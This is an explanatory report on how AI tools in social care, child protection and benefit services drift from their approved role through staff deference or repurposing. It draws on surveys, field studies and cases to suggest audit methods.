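# Checking whether AI tools in human services keep to their intended role

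## AI tools in human services and what role drift is

A human service is an organisation whose staff assess people's needs or risks and decide on help, protection or benefits. Examples include child protection teams, adult social care departments, benefit offices and crisis lines. Laws and procedures guide much of the work, but staff still have to judge each person's situation themselves. *Guidance for developing data analytics tools explainers*, which the UK government published for children's social care, calls the work "highly intuitive and context-specific".

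Many of these services now give staff AI tools to help with such judgements, or with the paperwork around them. A service normally approves a tool for a particular job. Over the following months or years that job can change, because staff come to rely on the tool more than anyone planned or somebody finds a new use for it. The figures services ordinarily keep on their tools may look normal while this happens.

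A teacher might ring the council because a seven-year-old has a bruise on his arm and has been quiet all week. A social worker then has to decide whether to investigate, offer the family lighter help, or take no action. She can look up earlier reports, ring the school nurse, and ask the teacher what the boy said about the bruise, but she may still be unsure. An unnecessary investigation frightens the family and takes a worker away from another child, while failing to investigate when it is needed can leave the boy with a person who is hurting him. Experienced social workers could reasonably disagree about this decision.

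### Four kinds of tool

Lists of AI tools in social care tend to be long and mixed. Islington Council's staff procedure, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Adult Social Care* (2026), includes tools ranging from voice-to-text software to fall detectors and Alexa. Here it is more useful to sort tools by the judgement each should leave to a person. Most fall into four kinds.

A risk score is a statistical model's estimate, calculated from records, of how likely some event is. It is given as a number or as a band such as "high" or "low". Developers fit the model to old cases with known outcomes. In the teacher's case, a model might estimate from the family's past contacts with the council how likely the boy is to enter care within two years. That estimate is based on what happened to other children with similar records and doesn't take into account what the teacher noticed this morning. The social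 worker still has to judge whether the boy is in danger now.

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), the UK's benefits ministry, has a predictive model of this general type for child maintenance, the money that separated parents pay towards their children's upkeep. The model identifies payments at risk of breaking down, and caseworkers then step in early. DWP's own estimate, which appears in the National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers*, is that this keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears. In care homes, software can calculate a pain score from a resident's facial movements and a carer's observations, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Using AI in adult social care* (2026). The carer still has to judge whether the resident is in pain and what to do about it. (The same guidance credits AI-backed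 sensors with the capability to "think independently", which will not help anyone trying to write down what a sensor is for.)

Other tools select cases for review when a caseload is too large for staff to read in full. DWP is testing a machine learning model that picks out claims to Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for a Targeted Case Review, which checks whether the claimant receives the right amount. The Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains that a claim at risk of being incorrect may involve an overpayment, an underpayment or fraud. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP insists a member of staff will always make the decision on a selected case. The reviewer should therefore open the file without assuming that anything is wrong, particularly as only 21 per cent of reviews identify a payment error, according to the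 Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group at York Law School.

Such roles can depend on fine distinctions in wording. In a written answer of 22 October 2026 (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026), DWP stated that it does not use AI or machine learning to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". That is compatible with the trial as long as a reviewer exercises real judgement after the model selects a claim and before any investigation begins. If reviewers began to pass claims along because the model had selected them, the model would in effect be referring claims for investigation, even though DWP had not changed its policy.

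The AI tools that most social workers are likely to encounter write notes and summaries. Some transcribe a conversation and draft the record or assessment from it, while others condense a long case history. Most use generative AI, which is software trained on very large amounts of text to produce new text. The social worker should still judge what mattered in the conversation, what the person needs, and whether the draft is true. The Department of Health and Social Care requires a member of care staff to review any care plan written with AI, and acknowledges that evidence for truly personalised AI care plans is limited.

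AI tools appeal to human services because they can save time. In a pilot in Swindon's adult social care, the time to write up an assessment fell from 4 hours to 1.5, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *New AI guidance to cut paperwork and free more time for care* (2026). The assessment conversation also shrank, from 1.5 hours to 30 minutes, which is more surprising for a tool that cuts paperwork. Workers may have finished sooner because they no longer stopped to write, or because they asked fewer questions. The Department's list of everyday tasks for AI includes transcription and translation, but also "identifying gaps in support", which is a large part of what a social work assessment is for.

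Some chatbots answer the public directly. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about English councils and care providers, has one that answers questions, helps people understand how to complain and explains which matters the office can look at. Staff make every decision on a complaint, according to its *Introducing the new virtual assistant*. The chatbot would leave its role if it began applying the rules to a person's case instead of explaining them. Someone who reads its answer as a refusal may never send the complaint, so no member of staff would judge it. On a crisis line, the equivalent step would be judging whether the person typing is in immediate danger.

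### Role drift and its neighbours

A tool's *intended role* is the task, users and decisions a service approved it for, along with the limits the service set. *Role drift* occurs when what the tool does in practice moves away from that role over time. If a service reconsiders a tool and openly approves it for something new, the intended role has changed and the new use is not drift.

Role drift takes two forms. In *substitution*, people start letting the tool's output settle a question that the service wanted a person to judge. For example, a social worker who used to ring the school before looking at the risk score might now look at the score first and not ring if it is low. CELCIS, a Scottish centre for children's care and protection, lists among the risks of AI that practitioners "defer too much to AI rather than professional judgement". In *repurposing*, people use the tool for a task,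 decision or group for which the service never approved it. For example, a manager might use scores that the council bought for screening new reports to choose which open cases to close. Writers on data protection call this widening of purpose function creep.

A 2026 family court case illustrates how far the use of an AI tool can differ from the description of it. Cornwall Council had applied for care orders for three children, and an independent social worker wrote expert reports. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), she first said that Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, had helped her organise information and draft, but had done no analysis. In oral evidence she said that AI had generated the whole of one report from her notes. Two of the later reports still contained Copilot's remarks on its own drafting, including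 a remark that one version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. She maintained that the opinions were hers, and they may well have been. The court nonetheless gave her evidence no significant weight, partly because of the use of AI and partly because the evidence lacked rigour. This is not role drift in the strict sense, because it concerns one expert in one case rather than a service whose practice shifted over time, but a whole team could move from using AI to help with drafting to having it write the reports.

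People often confuse role drift with *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it, or to miss what the machine does not flag. A tool's users can have this bias from the day the tool arrives, whereas role drift requires a change. Automation bias can lead to substitution, but substitution can also have other causes.

*Model drift* is a change in a tool's accuracy caused by a change in the world or in the tool's data. Suppose the police redesign their form for reporting domestic incidents, and the council's model misreads the new codes, so its scores become less accurate. If social workers keep checking the scores as carefully as before, this is model drift but not role drift.

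### Why accuracy monitoring misses it

In the opposite case, the tool stays the same and its role changes. The following example uses invented numbers. A tool recommends for or against investigation on 1,000 reports a year, and staff may overrule any recommendation. An all-knowing observer can tell which recommendations are right.

| | Year one | Year three |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations from the tool | 100 | 100 |
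| Wrong recommendations that staff overrule | 60 | 10 |
| Right recommendations that staff overrule | 20 | 2 |
| Wrong final decisions | 60 | 92 |
| Accuracy of the tool | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy of the final decisions | 94% | 90.8% |
| Agreement between tool and staff | 92% | 98.8% |

The tool itself did not change between year one and year three. In year one, staff caught 60 of its 100 errors and introduced 20 of their own, so 60 families got the wrong decision. By year three, staff had nearly stopped overruling the tool, and 92 families got the wrong decision. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs that staff notice and correct, fell from 60% to 10%. The *override rate*, the share of all recommendations that staff do not follow, fell from 8% to 1.2%. A service that monitored only the tool's accuracy would see 90% in both years.

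A real service seldom learns the right answer about a family it never visited, so it may be tempted to judge the tool by how often its recommendations match staff decisions. Here that rate has risen from 92% to 98.8%, which makes the tool look better, but the whole increase comes from staff giving up their own judgement.

Accuracy monitoring also misses repurposing, because it tests a tool only on the task for which the service approved it. If a manager starts using screening scores to close cases, the accuracy calculation doesn't include those closures. A score that is excellent for screening may be useless for deciding which cases to close.

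Testing the tool is still useful. Researchers at the London School of Economics examined large language models, the systems behind most generative AI, using the adult social care records of 617 people. They warned that the models could be introducing gender bias into care decisions (Lepone, 2025, *AI-based gender bias could thwart care delivery, research finds*). Testing the output is the way to find this kind of fault, but finding out whether a social worker would notice and correct it requires studying the social worker.

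Role drift is not harmful by definition, because substitution can improve decisions if the tool is good enough. In the table, staff were right in three out of every four overrulings, but if they had been wrong in three out of four, deferring to the tool would have led to better decisions. A service that has never measured how often its staff are right to overrule the tool cannot know whether deference would help or harm. Even where substitution improves the average decision, it can make what a service tells the public false. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman promises that "a real person" will make every decision, and DWP has said much the same about its reviews.

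### How widely services use these tools

The Local Government Association's *Data and digital maturity in children's social care* (2026) gives the most detailed figures for English children's services. The Association, which represents councils, surveyed heads of data or digital in children's services from 13 November to 14 December 2025, and 110 of 151 authorities replied. Of these, 79% used AI in children's services, and 4% had an AI strategy specific to those services.

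Both figures need care. The survey asked whether the team used AI for "any work, tasks or processes", so a council where a few managers tidy their emails with Copilot counts the same as one that uses AI to score every referral. Copilot was the most common tool, used by 95% of the councils using AI, and the Local Government Association suspects that some of this use is informal, since Copilot comes with standard Microsoft products. A more telling figure is the 53% of AI-using councils that had Magic Notes, a tool designed for social work that a council has to buy separately. The councils that did not reply were also more likely to have a "requires improvement" rating from the inspectorate Ofsted (32%, against 15% of those that did), and it is hard to tell which way that skews the result.

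The 4% figure understates how much governance councils have. A further 38% had an AI strategy for the whole authority, 46% were developing one, and 74% had guidance for staff on using AI. But a council can have all of these documents without having written down which judgements a particular tool must leave to a person. Thirty-five per cent permitted AI tools on work devices, while 39% allowed them only where there was a clear service need.

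AI use has almost certainly grown, though no two surveys had the same questions and respondents. The Local Government Association's *State of the sector* (2025) covered all council services between December 2024 and February 2025. It found that the share of councils not using AI had fallen from 19% to 11% in a year, according to The MJ's *AI use increases but barriers remain*. The County Councils Network surveyed 37 county and unitary authorities in early 2025, according to UKAuthority's *County councils face barriers in deploying AI*. The network's *County Spotlight shines a light on how councils are embracing technology* reported that 85% of respondents used AI. Of those, 70% used it in adult social care and 54% in children's services. So about 46% of responding councils used AI in children's services, compared with 79% in the later and broader survey.

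Figures for individual staff are lower. In Community Care's *Use of AI rising among social workers, poll finds*, 30% of 861 practitioners used AI tools in their daily work in 2025, up from 21% of 713 in September 2024. Respondents to the trade publication's polls were self-selected, so the rise is more reliable than the percentages. Some staff also use AI that their employer has never approved, and which therefore has no intended role to drift from. Luke Geoghegan of the British Association of Social Workers pointed out, in Community Care's *First practice guidance for AI in social work warns of bias*, that social workers will come into contact with AI through ordinary Google searches.

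AI use is more uneven in adult care. According to the Department of Health and Social Care, many providers have yet to implement any AI. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work* found that customised tools are too expensive for many.

The trade body techUK, whose members include the suppliers, describes most current uses of AI in children's social care as "low-risk, supportive tasks" such as summarising records and transcribing meetings. These probably are the most common uses, but whether they are low-risk depends on how carefully staff read the summaries and transcripts, and government knows little about that. The Department for Education admitted it had "limited information" on the use of AI in practice when it opened its call for evidence, *AI and other digital technology in children's social care*. The department later published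 non-statutory national guidance for England, *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care*, on 20 November 2026, about a year after four-fifths of councils surveyed had reported using AI.

Checking how staff use a tool also takes some statistics, but only a third of the authorities in the Local Government Association survey had staff who used statistical analysis in their day-to-day work on children's services data. About half of those authorities said these staff were partially trained in it or not trained at all.

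## How support turns into substitution

A social worker who stops ringing the school when the risk score is low has probably had no trouble with the last forty low scores and has six other reports waiting. Few workers in her position have decided to hand their judgement to a tool. Much of the research on over-reliance attributes it to the limits of human attention. Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025) argues in *How Context Matters* that this leaves out the setting. She found that in Polish job centres, policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology itself all affected how well staff could oversee an automated system. A service can't do much about human attention, but it can change parts of the setting, such as a rota or a form.

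### Correct outputs lower vigilance

If a tool is right 98% of the time and its errors fall at random, the chance that the next 50 outputs are all correct is 0.98^50, or about 36%. A worker who handles five cases a day therefore has roughly a one-in-three chance of going two working weeks without encountering an error. Every check in those weeks takes time and finds nothing, so she has some reason to check less. She may also never hear about the errors she misses, so even a mediocre tool can look reliable to the people who use it.

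In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) describes this pattern in his own experiments. People came to rely more on a tool that gave them direct answers than on one that helped them deliberate. When the tool later gave wrong guidance, those who had come to rely on it were worse at spotting even obvious errors. The article is a summary for policymakers and gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it supports the direction of the effect but not its magnitude.

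*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) followed a tool that drafts radiotherapy plans, which set out how to destroy a tumour with radiation while sparing the healthy tissue around it. The study covered the tool's first 12 months of routine use at five sites of a North American hospital system. The 42 participants were 15 cancer doctors, 12 medical physicists, 8 administrators and 7 dosimetrists, the specialists who draw up the plans. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and observed 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

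Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved slightly. But a dosimetrist who normally made three or four candidate plans by hand now often stopped at one or two once she had seen the tool's version. "Maybe I'm skipping some of my usual tinkering," she said. No errors occurred, and the quality of the plans stayed within acceptable limits. Ehsan and colleagues call this *vigilance drift*, in which staff gradually check less and the change doesn't show up in the hospital's performance figures. The drift depended partly on the case. A senior doctor ignored the tool's plan for a patient with unusual anatomy, while some less experienced staff felt secure even in complex cases.

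The dosimetrist may have done nothing wrong. If the tool's plan is good, a third handmade alternative may be a poor use of her time, and even sceptics in the study thought it rational to move faster on routine cases. The worry is that she would have done the same with a subtly bad plan, and nobody tested that.

Most of the study's evidence is also self-reported. There was no comparison group working without the tool, and no measured error rate to compare with the interviews. Many of the clinicians expected AI to sideline or replace them, and one team used records of the tool's failings to stop a staff reduction, so they had an interest in showing that human skill was at stake, though they may still have been right. During the year, the researchers also added a display to the tool showing who had changed earlier plans and why, which makes the later months harder to interpret. The paper attributes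 quotations to physicists P13 and P14, although its table of participants stops at P12, an awkward slip in a study whose data are largely quotations. The study is a good reason to look for vigilance drift elsewhere, but a council can't use it to predict how common or how fast the drift will be.

An auditor looking for vigilance drift would start with how long staff spend before they accept an output, which records they open, and whether they first write down a view of their own. A fall over several months matters more than any single figure, provided the mix of cases has stayed similar. The auditor would also separate hard cases from easy ones, because quick approval may be sensible for a routine renewal but is hard to defend for a disputed injury to a child. One doctor in the radiotherapy study kept such a check on their own work, and used three rubber-stamped cases in a row as the trigger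 for a review with the tool off.

### Caseloads leave no time to check

Even an alert worker needs time to check a tool's recommendations. Suppose a team receives 40 a day and needs 15 minutes to read the file behind each, or ten hours in total. If the rota leaves only six hours for this, staff can check at most 24, and the tool in effect decides the other 16, whatever the service's policy on human judgement.

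An auditor can do this calculation from the caseload and the rota without watching anyone work. The only difficult figure is how long a proper check takes, which the auditor can find by asking a few experienced staff to do some. The auditor can also compare busy and quiet weeks. If staff override the tool much less often when reports pile up, they are probably short of time rather than convinced that it is right, although the cases may also differ in a busy week.

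Adding an explanation to each output may not help. Spatola cites an analysis from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance only under certain conditions, particularly when engaging with the explanation takes less effort than doing the task unaided and users have a real incentive to look for errors. If staff need 15 minutes to verify each explanation, the team above still has time to verify only 24.

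A tool that works well can also make time pressure worse. The Swindon pilot, for example, made assessments much quicker to write up. Careful checking becomes easier if managers leave some of the saved time for comparing the draft with what the person said. But if they fill all of it with more assessments, each worker has more drafts to check and no extra time to check them. An auditor should ask how managers used the saved time.

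### Disagreeing costs more than agreeing

Some case systems may let a worker accept a recommendation with one click but require a written reason to override it. The requirement is sensible because the service needs to know why its staff disagree with the tool, but it also makes overriding a recommendation more work than accepting it. A worker who is fairly sure the tool is wrong will write the note, but one who only has doubts, and has five minutes before a home visit, may well accept the recommendation instead.

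There is little direct evidence on the effect of the written reason alone, but an auditor can easily measure the difference in effort between accepting and overriding a recommendation. The auditor puts a dummy case through the system twice, accepting the recommendation once and overriding it once, and counts the clicks, compulsory fields and minutes. A service can reduce the difference by asking for a short reason either way. Participants in the radiotherapy study proposed a similar rule, that nobody could complete a plan until a second clinician had written down a justification. Staff can paste in the same sentence every time, so the auditor should also read a sample of the reasons.

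Blame is probably a stronger pressure than paperwork. Suppose a worker believes the tool is wrong with probability *p*. If she overrides it and it was right, she gets blame *B*. If she follows it and it was wrong, she gets less blame, *b*, because she did what the system recommended. Overriding is safer for her only when *p* × *b* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, that is, when *p* exceeds *B* / (*B* + *b*). If both mistakes brought equal blame, she should override whenever she thinks the tool is more likely wrong than right. If a mistaken override brings four times as much blame, the threshold rises to 80%, and she will follow a recommendation she believes is 70% likely to be wrong.

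A worker in this position can follow the tool without trusting it, and training about its weaknesses wouldn't change her incentives. To check for such incentives, an auditor can ask for two lists: cases where a worker overrode the tool and was wrong, and cases where a worker followed it and was wrong. The auditor can then compare what happened to the workers on each list. A service that has only ever compiled the first list has already shown its staff that it is more concerned about mistaken overrides.

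### Profiling unemployed people in Poland

Job centres in Poland used a profiling system between 2014 and 2019, according to GISWatch. It sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could apply for. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that the system used 24 items of information. Eight came from registration (age, gender, disability and so on), and the rest came from an interview in which clerks had to match each reply to a fixed list of answers. The question about the main obstacle to finding work had 22 options. About 30% of people fell into the third group, for those with serious difficulties such as chronic disease or addiction, and in practice job centres offered them little.

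The computer's profile was originally meant as advice that a clerk could accept or refuse, but early statistics showed clerks overriding it in just under 1 in 100 cases. The main reason they rarely did so was that they lacked the time to consider decisions in detail. They also feared repercussions from supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. The labour ministry had meanwhile said that it wanted more standardised decisions, which is unlikely to have encouraged clerks to override the profile.

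Staff rarely overrode the profiles, even though there was reason to doubt them. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the system failed basic methodological standards. Its data were unreliable, and its designers had fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. In the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed.

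The 1 in 100 figure still needs care, because clerks could disagree with a profile without refusing it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, drew on interviews, documents and statistics, and found that clerks who were critical of the algorithm were reluctant to override it but sometimes worked around it without openly correcting it. A clerk might, for example, choose whichever of the 22 obstacles would produce the profile she thought right. The records would then show that she agreed with the computer, when she had made the decision herself. An auditor who relied on the override rate would overestimate deference in that office and miss that staff were entering false data. Clusters of edited answers just before a profile is accepted would be one sign of this.

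Practice also varied by area. According to AlgorithmWatch, the computer made the final decision in many areas, while in others its result was one part of a broader assessment. All these offices had the same software, so the differences must have come largely from how they ran the work and who did it.

In 2018 Poland's Constitutional Court ruled against the system because the government, rather than parliament, had set the scope of the data it used, not because clerks deferred to the system. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

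### Unused skills decline

A worker can only overrule a tool well if she can still do the task herself. By the ninth month of the radiotherapy study, at least three of the dosimetrists said they had become slower and less proficient at planning by hand. In an informal workshop exercise, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without the tool, and they managed it but took longer than they used to. The paper gives no timings from before the tool arrived. When a physicist argued for protected practice time, an administrator replied that it would be hard to sell when they were 15% faster.

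In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. Doctors then used the tool for some examinations and not for others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for this drop of 6 percentage points ran from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

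Whether AI caused the drop is much less certain. The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed between them could be responsible. The workload rose from 795 examinations to 1,382, counting those done with AI, and tired or hurried doctors find fewer adenomas even if their skill hasn't changed. The patients may have differed too, although the association remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Even the examinations done with AI in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3% of cases, fewer than the same centres had found without AI in the first. The doctors' skills may have declined too far for the tool to make up for it, but after only three months a change in patients or workload seems at least as plausible.

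Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may have lost attention rather than skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around every suspicious spot may look less carefully without the boxes, but might recover quickly. Lost skill needs practice, while lost attention may need only a change in how people work. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from judging whether a child is safe at home, so the colonoscopy result is a reason to test for skill loss in social work but isn't evidence that it has happened.

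An auditor could begin by looking at times when the tool was unavailable. If a two-day outage stops an assessment team from working, or the team's decisions that week look very different from usual, the team may have lost the ability to work alone. Staff who joined after the tool arrived need a separate check, because they may never have learned to do the task without it. Comparing each worker with her own past performance would miss this, as she would show no decline. Some of the radiotherapy staff found their own ways to keep in practice. One made at least one plan a week without AI, and another ran a weekly bet in which colleagues predicted the tool's output before running it and the closest guess won a coffee. The bet is the more useful model for a busy service, because it takes little time and makes people form a view before they see the tool's output.

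### Staff who do not simply defer

Other studies of public decisions have less worrying results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested whether people follow an algorithm's prediction more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. Participants did not do so in any of the three experiments, which were run in the Netherlands with 605 people, 904 people and 1,345 civil servants.

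The second experiment did find *selective adherence*, meaning that participants were more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about the person's group, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm. The civil servants in the third experiment did not show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that they were more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm to pursue parents over childcare benefits. That may be right, but the explanation was offered after the fact, so the evidence for selective adherence among officials is weaker than the evidence against a general preference for machines.

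The experiments also measured bias towards computers, which is narrower than deference. A clerk who accepts all advice, whether from a computer or a colleague, would show no such bias, but the tool's output would still determine her decisions. A single experiment also could not reproduce the effect of a year of correct outputs or a supervisor who dislikes overrides. Selective adherence is a reason to break override rates down by group. Staff might override 10% of "high risk" recommendations overall, which looks healthy, but 15% for families from the majority population and 3% for families from a minority. Such a gap could also arise because the tool makes different errors for the two groups, so the auditor would need to read the cases before blaming the staff.

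*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analysed verbatim transcripts of discussions among child welfare caseworkers. The caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When they departed from a score, they pointed to the algorithm's heavy emphasis on history and on particular risk factors. These are recognisable professional reasons, though people can also produce good reasons for a decision they have already made. If substitution does occur in such a team, it is likely to begin with the extreme scores, and an average across all cases could hide it.

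For *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow interviewed 13 children's services practitioners in the UK and the US about three decision tools. She sorted their descriptions into three types of use and counted two people under more than one. Nine combined the tool's output with their own judgement, which Snow calls "artificing", five ignored the tool, and one deferred to it. Some staff using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a US child protection score, likewise did not refer cases when the tool required it. Little deference therefore does not show that staff are using a tool well, since they may be ignoring it.

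Those who combined the two tended to understand what data the tool used, accept that human judgement has limits, and see some value in the tool. They had often had a chance to improve it as well. Two practitioners who worked with the same tool complained that its data were out of date. One felt ignored and stopped using it, while the other joined a pilot to fix the problem and kept using it, checking with partner organisations about the children it flagged. Less reassuringly, the fifth condition was that people were comfortable with a tool that confirmed what they already thought. When Snow presented them with invented cases, seven of the nine also showed biases of their own, such as giving too much weight to a similar case from the week before.

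Snow's sample is too small to estimate how common deference is, and several things probably made it look rarer than it is. Five of the 13 people interviewed were not actively using the tool they described, the others had had theirs for less than a year, and the tools' designers had arranged the interviews. The only sign of deference came from an invented case. One practitioner first said that even five risk flags would not guide her decision, but when asked to imagine five flags on a child she knew and had no worries about, she said she would investigate at once.

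Snow suspects that this practitioner was being cautious rather than trusting the machine, and found nobody who would drop a concern because of a low score. In child protection, a worker who wrongly ignores a warning is in serious trouble, while one who investigates unnecessarily is usually not. The risk of blame may therefore push staff to follow high scores and disregard low ones. An auditor should check responses to high and low scores separately, because a team that always follows high scores and often overrides low ones can still have an unremarkable overall override rate.

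### Where deference is most likely

The evidence suggests that workers are most likely to defer to a tool when it gives a finished answer before they have formed their own, they seldom learn when it was wrong, and their schedule leaves no time to check. They are even more likely to defer if supervisors question them for overriding the tool but never for agreeing with it. The best evidence from human services concerns time and blame, since Polish clerks rarely overrode a system that many of their offices considered useless. The evidence on loss of vigilance and skill comes mainly from medicine and experiments, and is more tentative.

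Staff do not always defer to the tools, however. Some Polish offices treated the computed profile as one part of a wider assessment, while others let it determine the outcome. Most of Snow's interviewees described weighing a tool's output against what they knew, but some feared that deference would grow as the tools became more established. Telling staff to use their judgement is unlikely to prevent that if they have five minutes to do 15 minutes' work. This is one reason Green (2022) would require agencies to produce evidence that human oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

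## How tools take on purposes nobody approved

A team can check every output carefully and still use a tool for something its service never approved, even when staff aren't tired or hurried. This can start when a manager with a backlog notices that a score is already on the screen, or when a supplier adds a feature. The new use usually looks sensible to whoever starts it.

### Function creep and open decisions

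Writers on data protection used the term "function creep" for years without analysing it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defined it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper activity". That is, people begin using a system for something different in kind, but the change is hard to notice and so escapes debate. In Koops's view, function creep differs from innovation because people have not properly acknowledged that the change is large and needs discussion.

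Suppose a council buys a risk score for screening new reports. In spring, a team leader adds the score to the list of open cases so staff can find it easily. In summer, somebody sorts the list by score, and by autumn the team looks first at the lowest-scoring cases when it needs to close some. Nobody decided that the score should guide closures, and each step seemed too small to take to a committee.

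"Imperceptibly" is an awkward word here, since the team leader knew what she was doing. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation, argues in a published critique that people wrongly treat function creep as an exception, when the possibility of adding functions is a core feature of algorithmic systems. That is a good reason to look for new uses routinely instead of waiting for a scandal. Auditors still need to tell creep from an open decision, and they can do so by asking whether somebody with authority over the tool saw the new use described as a new use, and agreed to it, before it became routine.

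### Five routes and their traces

The closure list is an example of a score being reused for another decision, which is easy because the score already exists. Access logs may show staff outside the screening team opening scores, and closure notes or panel minutes may mention them. If staff only sort a list by score, they leave no written mention of it, but the auditor can compare how often the team closed low-scoring and high-scoring cases before and after the score appeared on the list.

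A tool can also reach new users or clients. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) reports that New York's labour department extended its unemployment fraud detection tool to the Excluded Workers Fund, a separate scheme for workers who could not get ordinary unemployment benefit. A model fitted to one group may be wrong about another, particularly one with less complete wage records. An auditor can find this kind of change by comparing the job titles on the tool's user accounts, and the ages and programmes of the people it processes, with those the service approved.

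New data can change what an output means while its name and appearance stay the same. If a council adds rent arrears to a child protection score, the score may rise for families in debt, and the council will have brought housing debt into child protection without discussing it. The data may arrive for reasons unrelated to any particular tool. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes how US federal funding supports child welfare agencies that adopt a data system able to exchange records with courts, schools and the public health insurer Medicaid. Signs of new data are new data-sharing agreements, a longer list of input fields, and sometimes a sudden jump in average scores although the families coming in have not changed.

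Suppliers can add functions to a tool through an ordinary update. In *Emerging AI issues and trends in adult social care*, Lacey (2026) gathered views from suppliers, councils and other organisations for the Social Care Institute for Excellence. Contributors worried that some tools were moving from transcribing to inferring, which makes it harder to tell what the person said from what the AI inferred and what the practitioner concluded. After an update, a note-taking tool might add a heading such as "risks identified". The supplier's release notes, which list the changes in each version, should mention the new heading, and an auditor can also search the service's records for the date it first appears.

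Unapproved use is hardest to trace when it begins with a general assistant that a service bought for clerical work. A worker who asks Copilot to shorten a case history can then ask whether the mother is playing down the violence, without new software or another login. If the service logs what staff type, an auditor can read a sample, but the log won't include what a worker types into a private account on her own phone. Sometimes the finished document reveals the use, as leftover Copilot remarks did in the Cornwall case.

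This may be a common route in the United States, where the Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) surveyed 1,179 social workers and found that 63.5% used AI in their current role. In interim results from 860 respondents, most of the AI users relied on general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT, according to the University of Texas at Austin. The university's *Moritz Center for Societal Impact releases full findings from national AI survey* lists correspondence, reports and documentation as the most common uses. Using AI for reports could mean anything from correcting the spelling of an assessment to asking for its conclusion, so the survey can't establish how many social workers asked AI for conclusions. In Victoria, Australia, a privacy regulator ordered the child protection department to block ChatGPT after a worker used it on a court report.

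### The CANS assessment

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment (CANS) has 104 items in eight areas. Its designers meant it to help the people around a foster child describe the child's needs, including mental health needs, and plan individual care, not to predict anything.

Saxena and Guha studied how the CANS assessment was used at a Wisconsin agency that provides child welfare services under contract to the state. Saxena observed 80 of the agency's meetings, then interviewed 20 staff. An algorithm takes the CANS answers and produces three results: the mental health services the child should get, the level of foster care from 1 to 5, and the rate the state pays the foster parents. Staff complete the assessment within 30 days of a child's arrival or move, and again every six months. They get much of their information from the foster parents, whose pay depends on the answers.

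When a foster child settles down, the child's score falls and so does the payment. One supervisor said foster parents who gave a child a normal social life could end up with half the rate of those who made no effort. Another described foster parents who had received $1,500 for one child and demanded the same for the next, and said case managers came under pressure to score children higher. Caseworkers also had reason to exaggerate because good foster homes were scarce and a higher payment could stop a placement from breaking down. Newer staff learned from experienced colleagues how to raise a score without attracting attention.

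People also altered scores for reasons other than money. One team raised a child's scores ahead of a mental health crisis that came every year around the holidays, because the assessment covers behaviour over the past 30 days and would not have reflected it in advance. When residential centres were full, staff altered scores to justify whatever placement was available.

As a result, some children went to services they did not need, and the new uses damaged the original one because the scores no longer reflected children's real mental health needs. A clinical therapist at the agency did not object to CANS as a structured way to talk about a child, but she said people were instead entering data and basing decisions on whether the numbers had improved. She pointed out that children's behaviour often gets worse when they start therapy, because they are beginning to face what happened to them.

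The state required the agency to use the CANS algorithm, so somebody in authority had accepted its three new outputs. That makes the algorithm a less clear case of unapproved use. Under Koops's definition, it would still be function creep if nobody acknowledged how large the change was. There is some sign of this, since staff recognised the assessment but often did not recognise the algorithm as something separate. The altered scores are a clearer case, because no one had approved using the assessment to negotiate pay.

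The study covers one agency and can't establish how often staff altered scores. Fourteen of the 20 interviewees were supervisors or specialists in finding children permanent homes, only two were case managers, and none were foster parents. But it describes how the gaming worked in enough detail for an auditor to look for it elsewhere. Caseworkers generally scored CANS on paper while talking to foster parents and entered the answers later. An auditor could compare the two versions, and could also check whether scores bunch just above the point where the payment rises.

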